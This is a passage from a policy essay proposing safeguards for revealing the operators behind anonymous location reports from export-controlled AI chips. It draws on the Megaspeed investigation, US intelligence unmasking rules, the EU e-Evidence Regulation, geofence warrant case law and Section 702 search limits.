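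Commerce said it listed Megaspeed because of a "significant risk" of diversion, which falls short of finding that the company had diverted anything. Alibaba owns Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the other six companies. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. A reviewer should not treat a listing as independent proof, particularly against a linked company, because the listing may rest on the same evidence as the request.

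The October 2025 coverage of Megaspeed shows how easily one source can look like several. *Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (Investing.com, 2025) says the Times relied on more than six current and former officials and other people familiar with the companies, all anonymous. Days later, Senator Tom Cotton cited a recent report on Megaspeed in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (Cotton, 2025), and his office publicised his request for an investigation in *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025). Commerce had already opened one the year before. Someone who counted the officials, the newspaper and the senator separately might have thought that three sources agreed, when much of the information may have come from the investigators.

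The secret evidence was no more conclusive. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* cites a CNN report that officials disagreed about intelligence suggesting that China had recruited a Megaspeed executive. The Attorney General said investigators had reached no conclusion, and China calls the accusation groundless. Even if true, the accusation would not show that any particular chip had left Malaysia or Singapore.

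Officials knew from 2024 which company they were interested in and asked for its sales records in May 2025, so lack of a name did not hold up the investigation. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a partisan account that relies on unnamed sources, claims that Singapore asked for American help in tracing server shipments and received little. If so, the obstacle was poor cooperation between governments, and an opening key would not have removed it.

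Anonymous reports could still have helped to locate the hardware. The key holders could have used serial numbers from the sales records to test whether any reports from mainland China came from Megaspeed's chips. The company would have struggled to explain a match, but finding none would have proved little, because diverted chips might have been offline. NextShark describes a business in which Megaspeed rented much of its equipment to Alibaba. The test would not have detected those rentals, because a chip in Malaysia reports from Malaysia even if its user is in China.

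## Who may ask and what the request must contain

The Commerce and Justice departments, intelligence officials, Nvidia and the government of Singapore all had a part in the Megaspeed investigation. Any of them might have wanted to know whether Megaspeed's chips were reporting from mainland China, but each would have used the answer differently. A rule on unmasking therefore has to settle who may apply to the reviewer and what the application must contain.

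### Six possible requesters

The last column of the table is a proposal. "Direct" means that the requester may apply to the reviewer without an intermediary. None of the six requesters would hold the opening key.

| Requester | Legitimate purpose | Likely abuse | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control agency | Finding diverted chips | Mapping lawful data centres | Direct |
| Prosecutors | Finding suspects and witnesses in a smuggling case | Searching an operator's affairs for other offences | Direct, within an open investigation |
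| Intelligence services | Exposing smuggling by a hostile state | Measuring foreign companies' computing power | Through the export-control agency |
| Chip maker | Cancelling a copied key, tracing a dishonest reseller | Punishing customers who resell chips or buy from rivals | None |
| Foreign government | Enforcing its own trade and criminal law | Spying on foreign companies or on its critics | Through the export-control agency |
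| Private litigant | Recovering stolen servers | Learning a competitor's capacity | None |

The export-control agency has the strongest claim to request unmasking because it polices diversion and can check a suspicion against its own licence files. Those files also make it the requester best able to map the whole industry by requesting one name after another. The June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives would require Commerce to ask the public how companies should share chip information securely, but it doesn't specify which other agencies may use the resulting record. An unmasking rule should specify those agencies.

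Prosecutors can reasonably apply directly too, since a defendant can contest their evidence in open court. The reviewer should limit prosecutors' use of the name to the offence in the request. Otherwise, an inquiry that finds no smuggling could turn into a search of the operator's tax records.

It is harder to decide whether intelligence services should be allowed to ask. An analyst estimating a country's AI capacity can truthfully claim that almost any operator's name would help, whether or not the chip is linked to a violation. It therefore seems better for the service to give its evidence to the export-control agency, which would apply only if it suspected a violation. The service might then use the agency to get names for its own purposes, so the request should list everyone who will see the name.

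A chip maker will often learn the buyer's name anyway, when investigators consult its sales records. It could avoid this by depositing a copy of those records with the reviewer. The maker does need to know which chip a copied key came from in order to cancel the key, and the agency can tell the maker this after the agency's own request succeeds.

A private litigant, such as a cloud company whose servers were stolen, already has the serial numbers. A court could order the matching test on only those chips, which would show whether they are still reporting and from where. If the police take no interest in the theft, the company would not learn who is running its servers. That is a real loss, but giving names to private litigants would let companies bring weak lawsuits to unmask their rivals.

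### How American officials ask for a hidden name

American intelligence agencies have their own procedure for revealing hidden names, which they also call unmasking. When the National Security Agency (NSA) reports on foreigners' communications, it usually hides the identity of any American involved behind a phrase such as "a named U.S. company". Officials who read the report can ask for the name.

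The common rules date from January 2018, when the White House's *Procedures for Responding to Requests for Identities of United States Persons* ordered the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, to issue them. Under ODNI's *Requests for Identities of U.S. Persons in Disseminated Intelligence Reports*, federal, state, local, tribal and territorial bodies may request a hidden name. The agency that issued the report must record who is asking, which report contains the hidden name, who will receive the name, and a "fact-based justification" of why each recipient needs it for their work. Only the head of that agency, or someone the head has authorized in writing, may approve the request. If the information came from another agency, that agency must also agree.

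The legal test depends on the agency. At the NSA, the name must meet one of several conditions, such as being necessary to understand the intelligence, and the recipient must have a "need to know" it. Neither requirement measures how likely it is that the American did anything wrong. ODNI (2026) gives these yearly totals for all the agencies:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,693 | 12,613 | 14,174 |
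| Approved, at least in part | 9,757 | 11,796 | 13,380 |
| Denied in full | 290 | 300 | 239 |

In 2025, agencies approved 94% of requests at least in part and denied fewer than 2% outright. Officials had withdrawn the rest or were still waiting for a decision. These figures leave out one agency, which had not yet supplied its numbers. The totals don't show whether officials ask only when they have a good reason or the test is easy to pass. A chip authority should publish the reasons for its refusals, with names removed, so that outsiders can tell.

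The totals also count requests, and one request can cover many names. The NSA alone revealed 24,487 identities in 2025 from reports containing information it gathered under Section 702, a law on surveillance of foreigners abroad. That was nearly double the 2024 figure, and ODNI attributes the increase to one report about foreign attempts to break into critical infrastructure. Good Morning America noted that an earlier edition could count the same person or company more than once, so the figure is not the number of people identified.

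President Trump had criticised unmasking requests by Susan Rice, a former national security adviser. The 2018 rules add a safeguard for members of an incoming president's transition team. The agency must get its general counsel's agreement before revealing their names, and must inform the intelligence committees in Congress within 14 days.

A chip authority could not easily copy this safeguard. The NSA already knows the name behind the phrase, so the official who decides can see that the name is sensitive. In a group-signature scheme, nobody knows the name until the key holders decrypt it, so a reviewer can't tell whether a request will identify a small cloud company or a foreign defence ministry. The key holders could first send the name to the reviewer, who could still withhold it from the requester.

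### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

The EU has a newer system for obtaining evidence from internet companies, and it depends less on trust in the requester. *EU e-Evidence* (Judge-Raza, 2026) gives its starting date as 18 August 2026. According to *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (The Irish Times, 2026), authorities in one member state can for the first time demand data directly from a service provider in another. Denmark is the only member state that has not joined.

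Under the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225*, authorities may use these orders only in criminal cases or to enforce certain prison sentences. Each order must be necessary and proportionate, and the authority must have been able to issue a similar one domestically under the same conditions. Other requirements depend on the type of data.

| | Data that identifies a customer | Traffic data and the contents of messages |
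|---|---|---|
| Who may issue the order | A judge, court or public prosecutor | A judge or court |
| Which crimes justify it | Any | Those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and some listed offences |
| Must the authority notify the provider's host country? | No | Usually |
| Can police act first in an emergency? | Yes, if national law allows it | No |

Other investigators, such as the police, can draft an order, but someone listed in the second row must approve it. A prosecutor who wants traffic data needs a judge's approval too, according to eucrim's *E-evidence Regulation and Directive Published*.

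The Regulation covers communications, domain-name and data-storage services, so it probably wouldn't apply to the holders of an opening key. But the name behind one report resembles data that identifies a customer, while a record of the chip's movements is closer to traffic data, which the Regulation defines to include a device's location. Testing a seized server against five months of old reports would produce such a record. A chip scheme modelled on the EU's rules would therefore set stricter conditions for the matching test than for revealing a single name, at least when the test covers a long period.

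A prosecutor is a poor model for the reviewer, however, because he may be building the case himself. The EU lets prosecutors approve orders for names because it considers names some of the "least intrusive" data (EUR-Lex, *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*), but an operator's name joined to a location report reveals more than a name alone.

Two other provisions are worth copying. The first lets a suspect or his lawyer ask for an order, subject to national law. A reseller accused of sending 200 servers to Shanghai could use a similar right to have the key holders test those servers' serial numbers. If the servers were still reporting from Malaysia after the alleged shipment, that would be strong evidence in his favour. Under the second, investigators may demand data that a provider holds as part of a public authority's infrastructure only if that authority is in their own country.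 A chip scheme might similarly exempt chips that foreign governments run.

*Critical Issues in the New EU Regulation on Electronic Evidence* objects that direct orders let investigators reach data about another country's citizens without any scrutiny by judges in the provider's country. EU members at least share a charter of rights and a top court, but governments on opposite sides of an export-control dispute share neither. For this reason, the table above routes foreign governments' requests through the export-control agency.

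### Contents of a request

The American and European forms both identify the data and require reasons. Neither has a space for facts that count against the request. A chip request should contain all of the following:

- The exact report, identified by its hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters a single character. The key holders would recompute the code before decrypting, so nobody could use an approval for one report to open another.
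- The suspected violation and the rule it would break. "Suspicious activity" is too vague, because the requester could decide afterwards what it had been looking for.
- The supporting facts, with the source of each and any motive the source may have.
- The facts that point the other way. The operator isn't there to raise them, so the official who signs the request should have to certify that he has left none out.
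- The milder steps already tried, with their results, and a reason for any step the requester skipped.
- The information the key holders will reveal, and each person who will see it.
- The date by which those people will delete it.

Cryptography can help enforce the list of recipients. If several key holders share the opening key, each can encrypt its part of the decryption for the named official, who combines the parts. None of the key holders then learns the accelerator's identity, and nobody who intercepts the messages can read them.

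The key holders need only part of the file. Under the EU system, a service provider receives a certificate that omits the summary of the case and the argument for necessity. Chip key holders could likewise work from the hash, the list of recipients and the reviewer's signed ruling, so they would not see informants' names.

### Milder steps

The chip authority should first preserve the report. EU investigators can order a provider to preserve data for 60 days, and for another 30 if necessary, while they prepare a request to see it. The authority could suspend the deletion of one report in the same way. A smuggler who switches off the chip in the meantime can't withdraw a report the chip has already signed.

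The authority can then try four steps, starting with the one that reveals least.

1. Send a fresh challenge from another landmark server during the same session. This tells nobody anything about the operator beyond a second reply time.
2. Ask all the operators in the region whether they had network trouble at that hour. The operator concerned could have the chip sign the answer with the same tag as the suspicious report, which would explain the anomaly without giving a name. A smuggler could lie, so the answer counts for more if the authority can check it against an internet provider's public notice of a fault.
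3. Check the sales records. The manufacturer can count how many chips of that model it has sold for use in the region, to how many buyers, and how many of those chips buyers have reported as stolen or scrapped. Totals are often enough, and investigators needn't read any customer's file.
4. With the reviewer's approval, reveal the licensed region only, if the chip encrypts it separately.

The second step can warn a smuggler, who may then move his other chips. A requester with good reason to fear this could skip the step, but the mere possibility of alerting the suspect shouldn't be enough by itself, because it exists in nearly every case.

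The licensed region is less informative when a chip has only failed to prove its location than when a landmark server has placed it in Hong Kong. Suppose a chip claims to be in Malaysia but answers too slowly to prove it. If it is licensed for Thailand, the claim contradicts the licence, even if network delay caused the slow answer. If it is licensed for Malaysia, the authority learns little from the match, because a careful smuggler would also claim the licensed region.

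### A model request and the ruling

The request below concerns one of the reports that failed both timing checks in the million-chip example. All its details are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report | Hash 7F3A-91C2 (shortened), 3 November, 21:14; claims to be in Malaysia |
| Suspected violation | Someone has moved the chip out of Malaysia without the export licence this requires |
| Supporting facts | Our engineers' logs show that the fastest of 20 replies took 42 milliseconds to reach Kuala Lumpur and return, and 45 for Singapore. Chips in Malaysia normally take less than 25. We estimate that between 13% and 60% of chips with two such failures are diverted, depending on how often one fault slows both replies. |
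| Facts pointing the other way | Both replies may have used the same cable. One operator in Malaysia reported a slow connection that evening. A lawful chip with a bad connection could produce the same times. |
| Milder steps | Fresh challenge: failed. Question to 40 operators: 31 answered, and none claimed the report. Sales records: no thefts of this model. Licensed region: not yet opened. |
| Disclosure | The licensed region and then the first buyer, to two named export-control officers |
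| Deletion | 30 days after the buyer accounts for the chip; otherwise at the end of the case |

The reviewer should use the low estimate of 13%, because the requester hasn't shown that the two replies failed for separate reasons. Under the illustrative thresholds for staged unmasking, that is enough to disclose the licensed region (9%) but not the first buyer (20%). The reviewer therefore lets the key holders open the region label and makes disclosure of the buyer's name conditional on what the label shows.

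Suppose that 20% of diverted chips report a region other than the licensed one, because smugglers often give the same settings to chips from several sources. Suppose also that 2% of chips that were not diverted report the wrong region, because their operators have moved them lawfully and the register is out of date. A diverted chip is then ten times as likely as any other to show a mismatch, so a mismatch raises the chance of diversion from 13% to about 59%, while a match lowers it from 13% to about 11%.

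The ruling could read:

> The key holders may open the licensed region of report 7F3A-91C2. If it is Malaysia, they may open nothing more. Otherwise, they may also open the first buyer's identity. Only the two officers named in the request may receive the results.

A 59% chance would also exceed the 40% threshold for identifying the exact chip, but the requester didn't ask for the serial number and the reviewer shouldn't volunteer it. If the region turns out to be Malaysia, the authority can apply again with better evidence about the network. For example, if it shows that shared faults cause only a tenth of all false flags, the chance of diversion would be about 30% even with a matching region, and the reviewer could release the buyer's name.

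### Emergencies

EU law defines an emergency narrowly, as an imminent threat to someone's life, physical integrity or safety, including one caused by damage to critical infrastructure. The American rules add "time-critical needs that pose significant risks to important U.S. interests" and allow immediate release where a delay could harm intelligence activities. Since the U.S. government justifies its chip controls by national security, an official could describe almost any diverted chip in those terms.

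An older NSA practice was stricter about time. The Intercept's *Disseminating the Identity of a U.S. Person When an Imminent Threat Exists* (2018) summarises internal guidance from 2005 that defined "imminent and immediate" as within 24 hours. An analyst could reveal the name of someone who had just been kidnapped, but not of someone who might be kidnapped in two weeks.

A chip scheme should adopt the European definition of an emergency. Suppose an attack is disabling hospital equipment, and police trace it to a machine whose chip signed a report within the past hour. This is an emergency because the operator could stop the attack by switching the machine off, if the police knew whom to call. A diverted chip still running in Shanghai does not meet the definition, because the authority can open its report just as well next week.

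The case is harder when a container of servers is due to leave port tonight and opening an earlier report might identify the shipper. Nobody's life is in danger, but tomorrow the servers will be out of reach. The sensible answer is to have a reviewer on call who can hear the request by telephone within an hour or two, so that the authority still needs approval before it learns the shipper's name.

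In a true emergency, the key holders could act on the requester's word, and the review would follow. After an emergency request, EU investigators must seek approval within 48 hours. American officials have five business days to give written reasons to the agency that released the name, and no outside body has to approve them. A name can spread widely in five days, and most of the evidence for a chip request exists before anyone sends it, so 48 hours is a reasonable limit. The reviewer should also have a deadline, perhaps another two days. The exception should cover only the operator's name, since a history of the chip's movements can wait.

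If the reviewer then refuses, everyone who received the name should have to delete it. EU investigators whose order is refused must withdraw it at once and delete the data or restrict its use, but the American rules on requests contain no such duty. Officials can still remember a name after deleting it, and an inspector may already have visited the building by then. The refusal should therefore also bar the requester from using the name, or anything it found through the name, in a later request or a licensing decision, unless the requester can show it got the same information independently.

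The reviewer should keep the request and the ruling, with the name removed, for at least five years, which is how long American agencies must keep theirs. If the authority deleted those records too, nobody could later check how many false emergencies an official had declared.

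## Preventing searches of many chips at once

A fishing expedition can take three forms, and a rule that stops one may not stop the others. An agency could ask for every report from a place or period in a single request. It could make hundreds of small requests, each based on its own suspicion, that together map a country's data centres, even if a reviewer checks each one carefully. Or it could unmask chips for a good reason and then reuse the names for something else, such as estimating a foreign rival's computing power or checking a company's tax returns.

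A single sweeping request can expose many legitimate chips to catch a few diverted ones. Suppose 20,000 chips in a region report once a week, and 20 of them are diverted. Unmasking one week's reports exposes 19,980 legitimate chips, or 999 for each diverted one. Under the threshold formula, the benefit of catching a diverted chip would have to be more than 999 times the harm of exposing a legitimate one. If the authority first runs the timing test from the million-chip example and unmasks only the reports that fail, it exposes about 200 legitimate chips and 19 diverted ones. That is still about 11 legitimate chips for each diverted one, but the test avoids 99% of the harm and misses one diverted chip.

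### Geofence warrants

American police already make a similar search when they use a geofence warrant to find out whose phones were near a crime. Google received the first of these warrants in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Cameras and witnesses suggested he had been on his phone as he approached, but the police learned little else. They obtained a warrant for data from Google's Location History, a service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google had worked out a three-step process with law enforcement for answering such warrants.

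| Step | What Google gave the police | Users | Nearest equivalent for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions of all phones within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour, without names | 19 | Anonymous reports from one area |
| 2 | Two hours of movements, inside and outside the circle, still without names | 9 | Other reports by the same chips |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 | Unmasking |

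One of the three was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery. He later pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal over the warrant.

The warrant hardly required officers to narrow the list from 19 users to three. They only had to "attempt to narrow down the list", using criteria they chose themselves. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in a concurring opinion that they first asked for further data on all 19 users and cut the list only because Google insisted. Even the data from the shorter list revealed trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

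Lower courts had disagreed about such warrants. In July 2024 a panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, held that there had been no search because Chatrie had voluntarily shared two hours of location data with Google. A month later, in *United States v. Smith*, a case about the armed robbery of a mail carrier in Mississippi, the Fifth Circuit held that obtaining the data was a search. It also held that geofence warrants are general warrants, which the Fourth Amendment was written to forbid, because Google had to search 592 million accounts to find a handful of phones. The defendants still lost because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith.

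On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that police conduct a search when they obtain someone's location history, even if it covers only two hours and even if it comes from a company. The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether each of the three steps was specific enough and supported by probable cause. Justice Jackson would have ruled the second and third steps unlawful because no judge supervised them. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, stressed that the data covered a short period and that Chatrie had chosen to share it.

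The Fifth Circuit was right that a geofence warrant is a search, but it is unsettled whether the court was right to reject such warrants altogether. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), it is unclear whether anyone can draft a valid one. The Fourth Circuit has scheduled argument in a remanded geofence case (Mealey's, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026), and Pennsylvania's highest court has agreed to hear a similar challenge (Lowrey, *Pa. Justices To Review Geofence Challenge Post-Chatrie*, 2026).

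### What carries over to chips

The constitutional ruling probably doesn't apply to AI chips. The majority relied on a phone following its owner into homes and doctors' offices. An AI chip sits in a rack and belongs to a company, often a foreign one with few rights under the American Constitution. The licence plate comparison in Legal 500's *When Does Smart Policing Become A Fourth Amendment Search?* (2026) fits chips better. A photograph of a car on a public road reveals little, but a network of cameras that can reconstruct weeks of driving may reveal much more. Similarly, one report shows that a chip was somewhere near Kuala Lumpur, while two years of named reports show how fast a company is building.

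The three steps don't fit chips well either. Police needed a warrant to get even the nameless data from Google, but a chip authority receives anonymous reports automatically, so the first legal check is missing. The second step may be impossible. Officers cut their list to three by tracking where each phone went, but with unlinkable reports the authority can't tell which ones came from the same chip. It would have to go straight from a large set of anonymous reports to names, unless the chips' tags lasted long enough to connect several reports.

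The objections to an open-ended search do apply. Chatrie's lawyers called the warrant a "fishing expedition through millions of Google accounts", according to Reason's *In Big Win for Fourth Amendment Advocates* (2026). *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data* (Fritze, 2026) quotes their warning that the government could draw a geofence around a church, a political rally or a gun shop. An agency could also draw one around a foreign defence ministry's data centre. The majority also repeated an old principle that a search "is not to be made legal by what it turns up", so finding 20 smuggled chips would not justify having opened 20,000 reports to look for them.

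### The FBI and Section 702

Rules on searching a database matter most when the data is already there. Under Section 702, American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. Americans' messages to those foreigners go into the same database, and the FBI can search it for an American's name or telephone number.

In the year to November 2021 the FBI counted up to 3.4 million such searches, about 1.9 million of them from a single inquiry into foreign attempts to hack critical infrastructure. Most of the 3.4 million may have been proper, but a Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court opinion released in 2023 disclosed more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026) places all of these in a single year, which is doubtful. In the most notorious case, an analyst searched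 for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign. Justice Department lawyers found that only eight of the names were connected closely enough with foreign influence to justify a search. A coalition of advocacy groups was still citing the episode in November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

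Convenience explains much of this. Until 2021 the FBI's software included Section 702 data in searches by default, so agents could search it without intending to. The FBI then made agents choose to include it and required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. By November 2023 the yearly count had fallen to about 57,000, although officials had changed the way they counted. In 2024 Congress put requirements for written reasons and prior approval into law.

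The Justice Department's inspector general put the FBI's compliance at 98.6% for the year to April 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. At the 2021 search volume, that rate would still mean about 48,000 improper searches a year. A chip authority that publishes a compliance rate should therefore also publish the number of openings.

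The count may be unreliable. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to software filters that let analysts narrow a large set of results to one American's messages without the required approval or records. Its ruling is still secret, so this account comes from press reports. A critical commentary, Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that such searches escaped both the audits and the annual total. If so, missing records could explain part of the apparent fall. A chip rule would need to count as a search any step that narrows a file towards one operator, including filtering a list of names that the authority has already unmasked.

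Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the court's March order allows collection to continue until March 2027. In April the House passed a renewal that would require FBI lawyers to approve searches of the collected data for Americans and make knowing violations a crime. The Senate voted in June against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Some lawmakers want to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which supporters of the Chip Security Act are also using. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that this was unsettled as of 18 November. Congress is also divided over whether officials should need a warrant before searching the data for an American.

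### Safeguards and their weaknesses

The simplest safeguard is to make the requester name each report it wants opened. A request for "all reports from the Hong Kong area in June" would fail automatically. But software can list 20,000 reports in a second and attach the same paragraph of reasons to each, so the requester also has to give a fact about each report that isn't true of most others from the area. Only eight of the names in the donor search would have passed this test.

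An authority can often learn what it needs from counts, such as whether more chips are reporting from a region than the licence files allow. Subtracting one count from another can still expose an operator. In the Hong Kong example, the drop in reports during the shutdown supported the informant's story, and it would also reveal the size of a lawful data centre. A separate body could receive the reports and give the authority only figures rounded to the nearest 500, but the rounding would hide a group of 20 smuggled chips.

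Caps deal with the slow survey, and they have to be surprisingly low. In the 20,000-chip region, the timing test wrongly flags about 200 honest chips a week. Network faults strike more or less at random, so those chips are close to a random sample of the whole region. An agency that unmasked all 200 could estimate the size of every large operator. For one with a quarter of the chips, the margin of error would be about

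1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200) = 6 percentage points,

which puts its true total of 5,000 chips between 3,800 and 6,200. There would also be a 99% chance of finding at least one chip from an operator with only 500. With 20 openings, the range for the large operator widens to between 1,200 and 8,800, and the agency would miss the small one more often than not.

A cap on each request does little by itself, because the requester can send more requests, so the rule also needs a yearly cap for each region. The yearly cap should cover all agencies together, or five agencies with 20 openings each could pool their results. However, a legislature has to choose the number before it knows how much smuggling there will be. A cap that is too low would protect smugglers in a year with a lot of smuggling, and officials may treat a high one as a target. The rule could let the reviewer raise the cap once a year,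 with published reasons.

Requiring separate approval each time a search widens would fix the defect Jackson saw in the Virginia warrant. After the key holders open one report, the authority should need a new ruling to see the same chip's earlier reports or those of neighbouring chips. Google resisted the officers' first demand, but a company has no duty to do that, and key holders who work for the government may be less inclined to. Even then, a reviewer who approved the first step may find it awkward to refuse the second, especially if the requester presents the results of the first as new evidence. A rule that each step must shorten the list wouldn't help much, since the requester could start with a longer one.

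Limits on reuse are the only protection against the third kind of fishing expedition, and they are the hardest to enforce. Officials may use the operator's name only for the violation in the request and may not share it with the tax office or trade ministry. But an official who knows that a company owns 3,000 chips can suggest an audit and give some other reason. In 2013 Reuters revealed that the US Drug Enforcement Administration trained agents to reconstruct the trail of an investigation to hide where a tip had come from. As a partial remedy, the reviewer could keep a confidential list of unmasked operators and check it against new tax and trade cases for two years. If unmasked companies turned up much more often than similar companies, the reviewer could demand the original case files.

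A strict limit also means officials must sometimes ignore real wrongdoing. Few legislatures would insist that nobody act on a purchase order that plainly shows a large fraud. They could let the reviewer release the name for a short list of serious crimes, but the list shouldn't include tax inquiries in general, or the exception would become a reason to search for wrongdoing.

Deletion limits what a future official can search. In July 2025, Google finished moving Location History onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. An authority could likewise delete reports after 30 days, but that would destroy useful evidence. The matching test on the server seized in Singapore relied on five months of old reports. It seems better to have a body that can't open the sealed reports keep them for about a year, and to delete names quickly when a suspicion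 proves wrong. No one can prove that every copy is gone, so deletion works best for data that few people ever received.

### Revealing only what several lists share

Cryptographers have proposed a way to search large sets of records while revealing very few of them. *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, by Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum (2014), uses the example of two men who robbed rural banks in Arizona and Colorado. The FBI obtained lists of the phones that had connected to towers near four of the banks, more than 150,000 numbers in all, and looked for a phone that appeared repeatedly. Nearly all of the numbers belonged to people who just lived or drove nearby.

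Under the protocol, the FBI would learn only the numbers common to the lists. In simplified form:

1. Several independent bodies, for example the police, a court and a watchdog, each choose a secret number. Call the secrets *a*, *b* and *c*.
2. The phone companies encrypt their lists so that no single body can read them.
3. Each body in turn adds its own secret layer to every entry and shuffles the list, removing part of the original encryption as it goes. The phone number *x* ends up as *x*ᵃᵇᶜ, calculated within a large finite set of numbers so that nobody can work backwards without the secrets.
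4. The same phone gives the same result in every list, so the bodies can find and count the matches without knowing whose they are. If there are too many, any one of them can refuse to go on.
5. Otherwise, each body removes its layer from the matches alone, and *x* appears.

This would suit a diversion inquiry very well. An authority could find out which chips reported from near Kuala Lumpur in March and from near Shanghai in June, and learn nothing about chips that stayed where they were. But the protocol needs the same *x* in both lists, and unlinkable reports from one chip share no such number. Tags don't help, because they change between March and June.

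The key holders could create the missing link themselves by adapting the matching test for seized chips. If they skip the division by a known chip's identity, the test gives *I*ᶻ, where *I* is the identity of the chip that sent the report and *z* is their secret exponent. The matching test uses a new *z* each time, but if they use the same *z* for both lists, a chip that appears in both gives the same *I*ᶻ in each. They can then open only the matching reports.

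That would work in principle, though there is no known proposal to do it for chips. It means applying the opening key to every honest report in both lists, which is the power the safeguards are meant to restrain. Whoever sees the results can also link all of a chip's reports until the key holders destroy *z*. The reviewer would also have to set the lists in advance, because a requester allowed to supply its own list could fill it with the identities of one company's chips and count how many were in a region. The search finds only chips that reported both before and after they moved, so it would miss new chips that smugglers ship in their original boxes.

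### When smugglers move chips in bulk

An investigator could fairly object that these limits suit cases where smugglers steal one chip at a time. The New Jersey warehouse case involved 40 pallets. In the server case, the alleged shipments to China totaled at least $510 million in a few weeks. If each request covers one chip and takes several days, a network could sell thousands of chips before the authority had opened a dozen reports. The network could also buy through many shell companies, so that opening a report would expose only one of them and might warn the rest.

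The objection is weaker when a network has few buyers, because a network that diverts many chips is also easier to find. Suppose that 60% of the reports that pass review come from diverted chips, and that one network supplied half of those. Each opening then has a 30% chance of leading to the network, and the chance that 12 openings all miss it is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%. A single opening that leads to the network gives investigators a purchase order with the serial numbers of many other chips. This calculation no longer holds if the network uses shell companies or if openings are capped at two or three a year.

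A batch request limited to one suspect shipment would answer much of the objection. If investigators have the shipment's serial numbers, they don't need any names. The key holders can run the matching test on the shipment's 500 chips against reports from China, and operators outside the shipment lose almost no privacy. The test reveals only where those 500 chips have been, and the buyer may well have an innocent explanation.

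Preventing searches of many chips at once is harder without serial numbers. Suppose freight records show that a suspect container reached Hong Kong on 2 June. About 100 chips around the city normally report a particular firmware version, but the following week 500 do, and no export licence accounts for the increase. About 400 of the 500 reports, or 80%, probably come from the shipment. That is far above a 20% threshold, but opening all 500 would expose about 100 unrelated chips. The estimate could also be badly wrong, for example if other operators installed the same firmware that week.

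The reviewer can guard against this by letting the key holders open ten of the 500 at random, and the rest only if at least five of those ten lead to the suspected supplier. If the estimate of 80% is right, the batch passes this check more than 99% of the time. If only 10% of the reports come from the shipment, the batch passes about one time in 600, and the authority normally stops after exposing around nine unconnected chips instead of 450. The reviewer would also need to set a separate cap for batches and require requests to identify a physical shipment with a date and a route. Otherwise, requesters could describe any survey as a search for a shipment, much as the FBI analyst treated 19,000 donors as one foreign plot.

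Such a request still would not expose a smuggler who patiently sends ten chips at a time through different ports, because no single shipment changes the counts noticeably. Finding those chips from their reports alone would require opening thousands of reports, and if only one chip in a thousand were diverted, this would do far too much harm to honest operators. Investigators would do better to look for the chips through informants and sales records.

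## Notice to the operator, appeal and remedy

An operator can't object to an unmasking it doesn't know about. Before the key holders open a report, nobody knows whom to tell. Afterwards, the authority may want to keep the unmasking secret while it looks for the chip. Under the procedure proposed here, an advocate represents the unnamed operator before the report is opened. The operator is then told within weeks of the opening unless a reviewer approves a delay, and some of the harm is repaired even if nobody broke a rule.

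### Warning an operator nobody can name

The simplest way to warn an operator is to notify every operator in the region. If the authority publishes the hash of the report it wants to open, each operator can search its own logs for that hash. Normally only the sender will find a match, so the notice can be public without identifying the sender to others. This method won't warn an operator that keeps no logs, and it will also alert a smuggler who keeps good ones.

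The authority could give more detail in a sealed message that only the chip that sent the report can read. Each chip could add a fresh public encryption key to every report and keep the private half. The authority would encrypt its message with that key and deliver it the next time the chip connects under the same tag, or post it on a public board that all operators download in full. The operator could then have the chip sign an anonymous reply. No known chip scheme includes this, though the cryptography is ordinary. But the message goes to whoever signed the report, so if a thief has copied a chip's key and used it to sign, the thief gets the warning instead of the chip's owner.

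The third possibility is a standing advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance who argues against each request on behalf of the unnamed operator. Queensland has had a similar official, the Public Interest Monitor, since the late 1990s. The Monitor can question the police and make submissions when they apply for warrants to install surveillance devices. Since 2015 the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has been able to call on outside lawyers, but mainly for new or significant questions of law, so they seldom test the facts of an ordinary application. An advocate for chip operators would have to appear in every case. He wouldn't warn anyone about the request. He also wouldn't know that the operator's cable had failed that evening, but he could ask whether the requester had checked.

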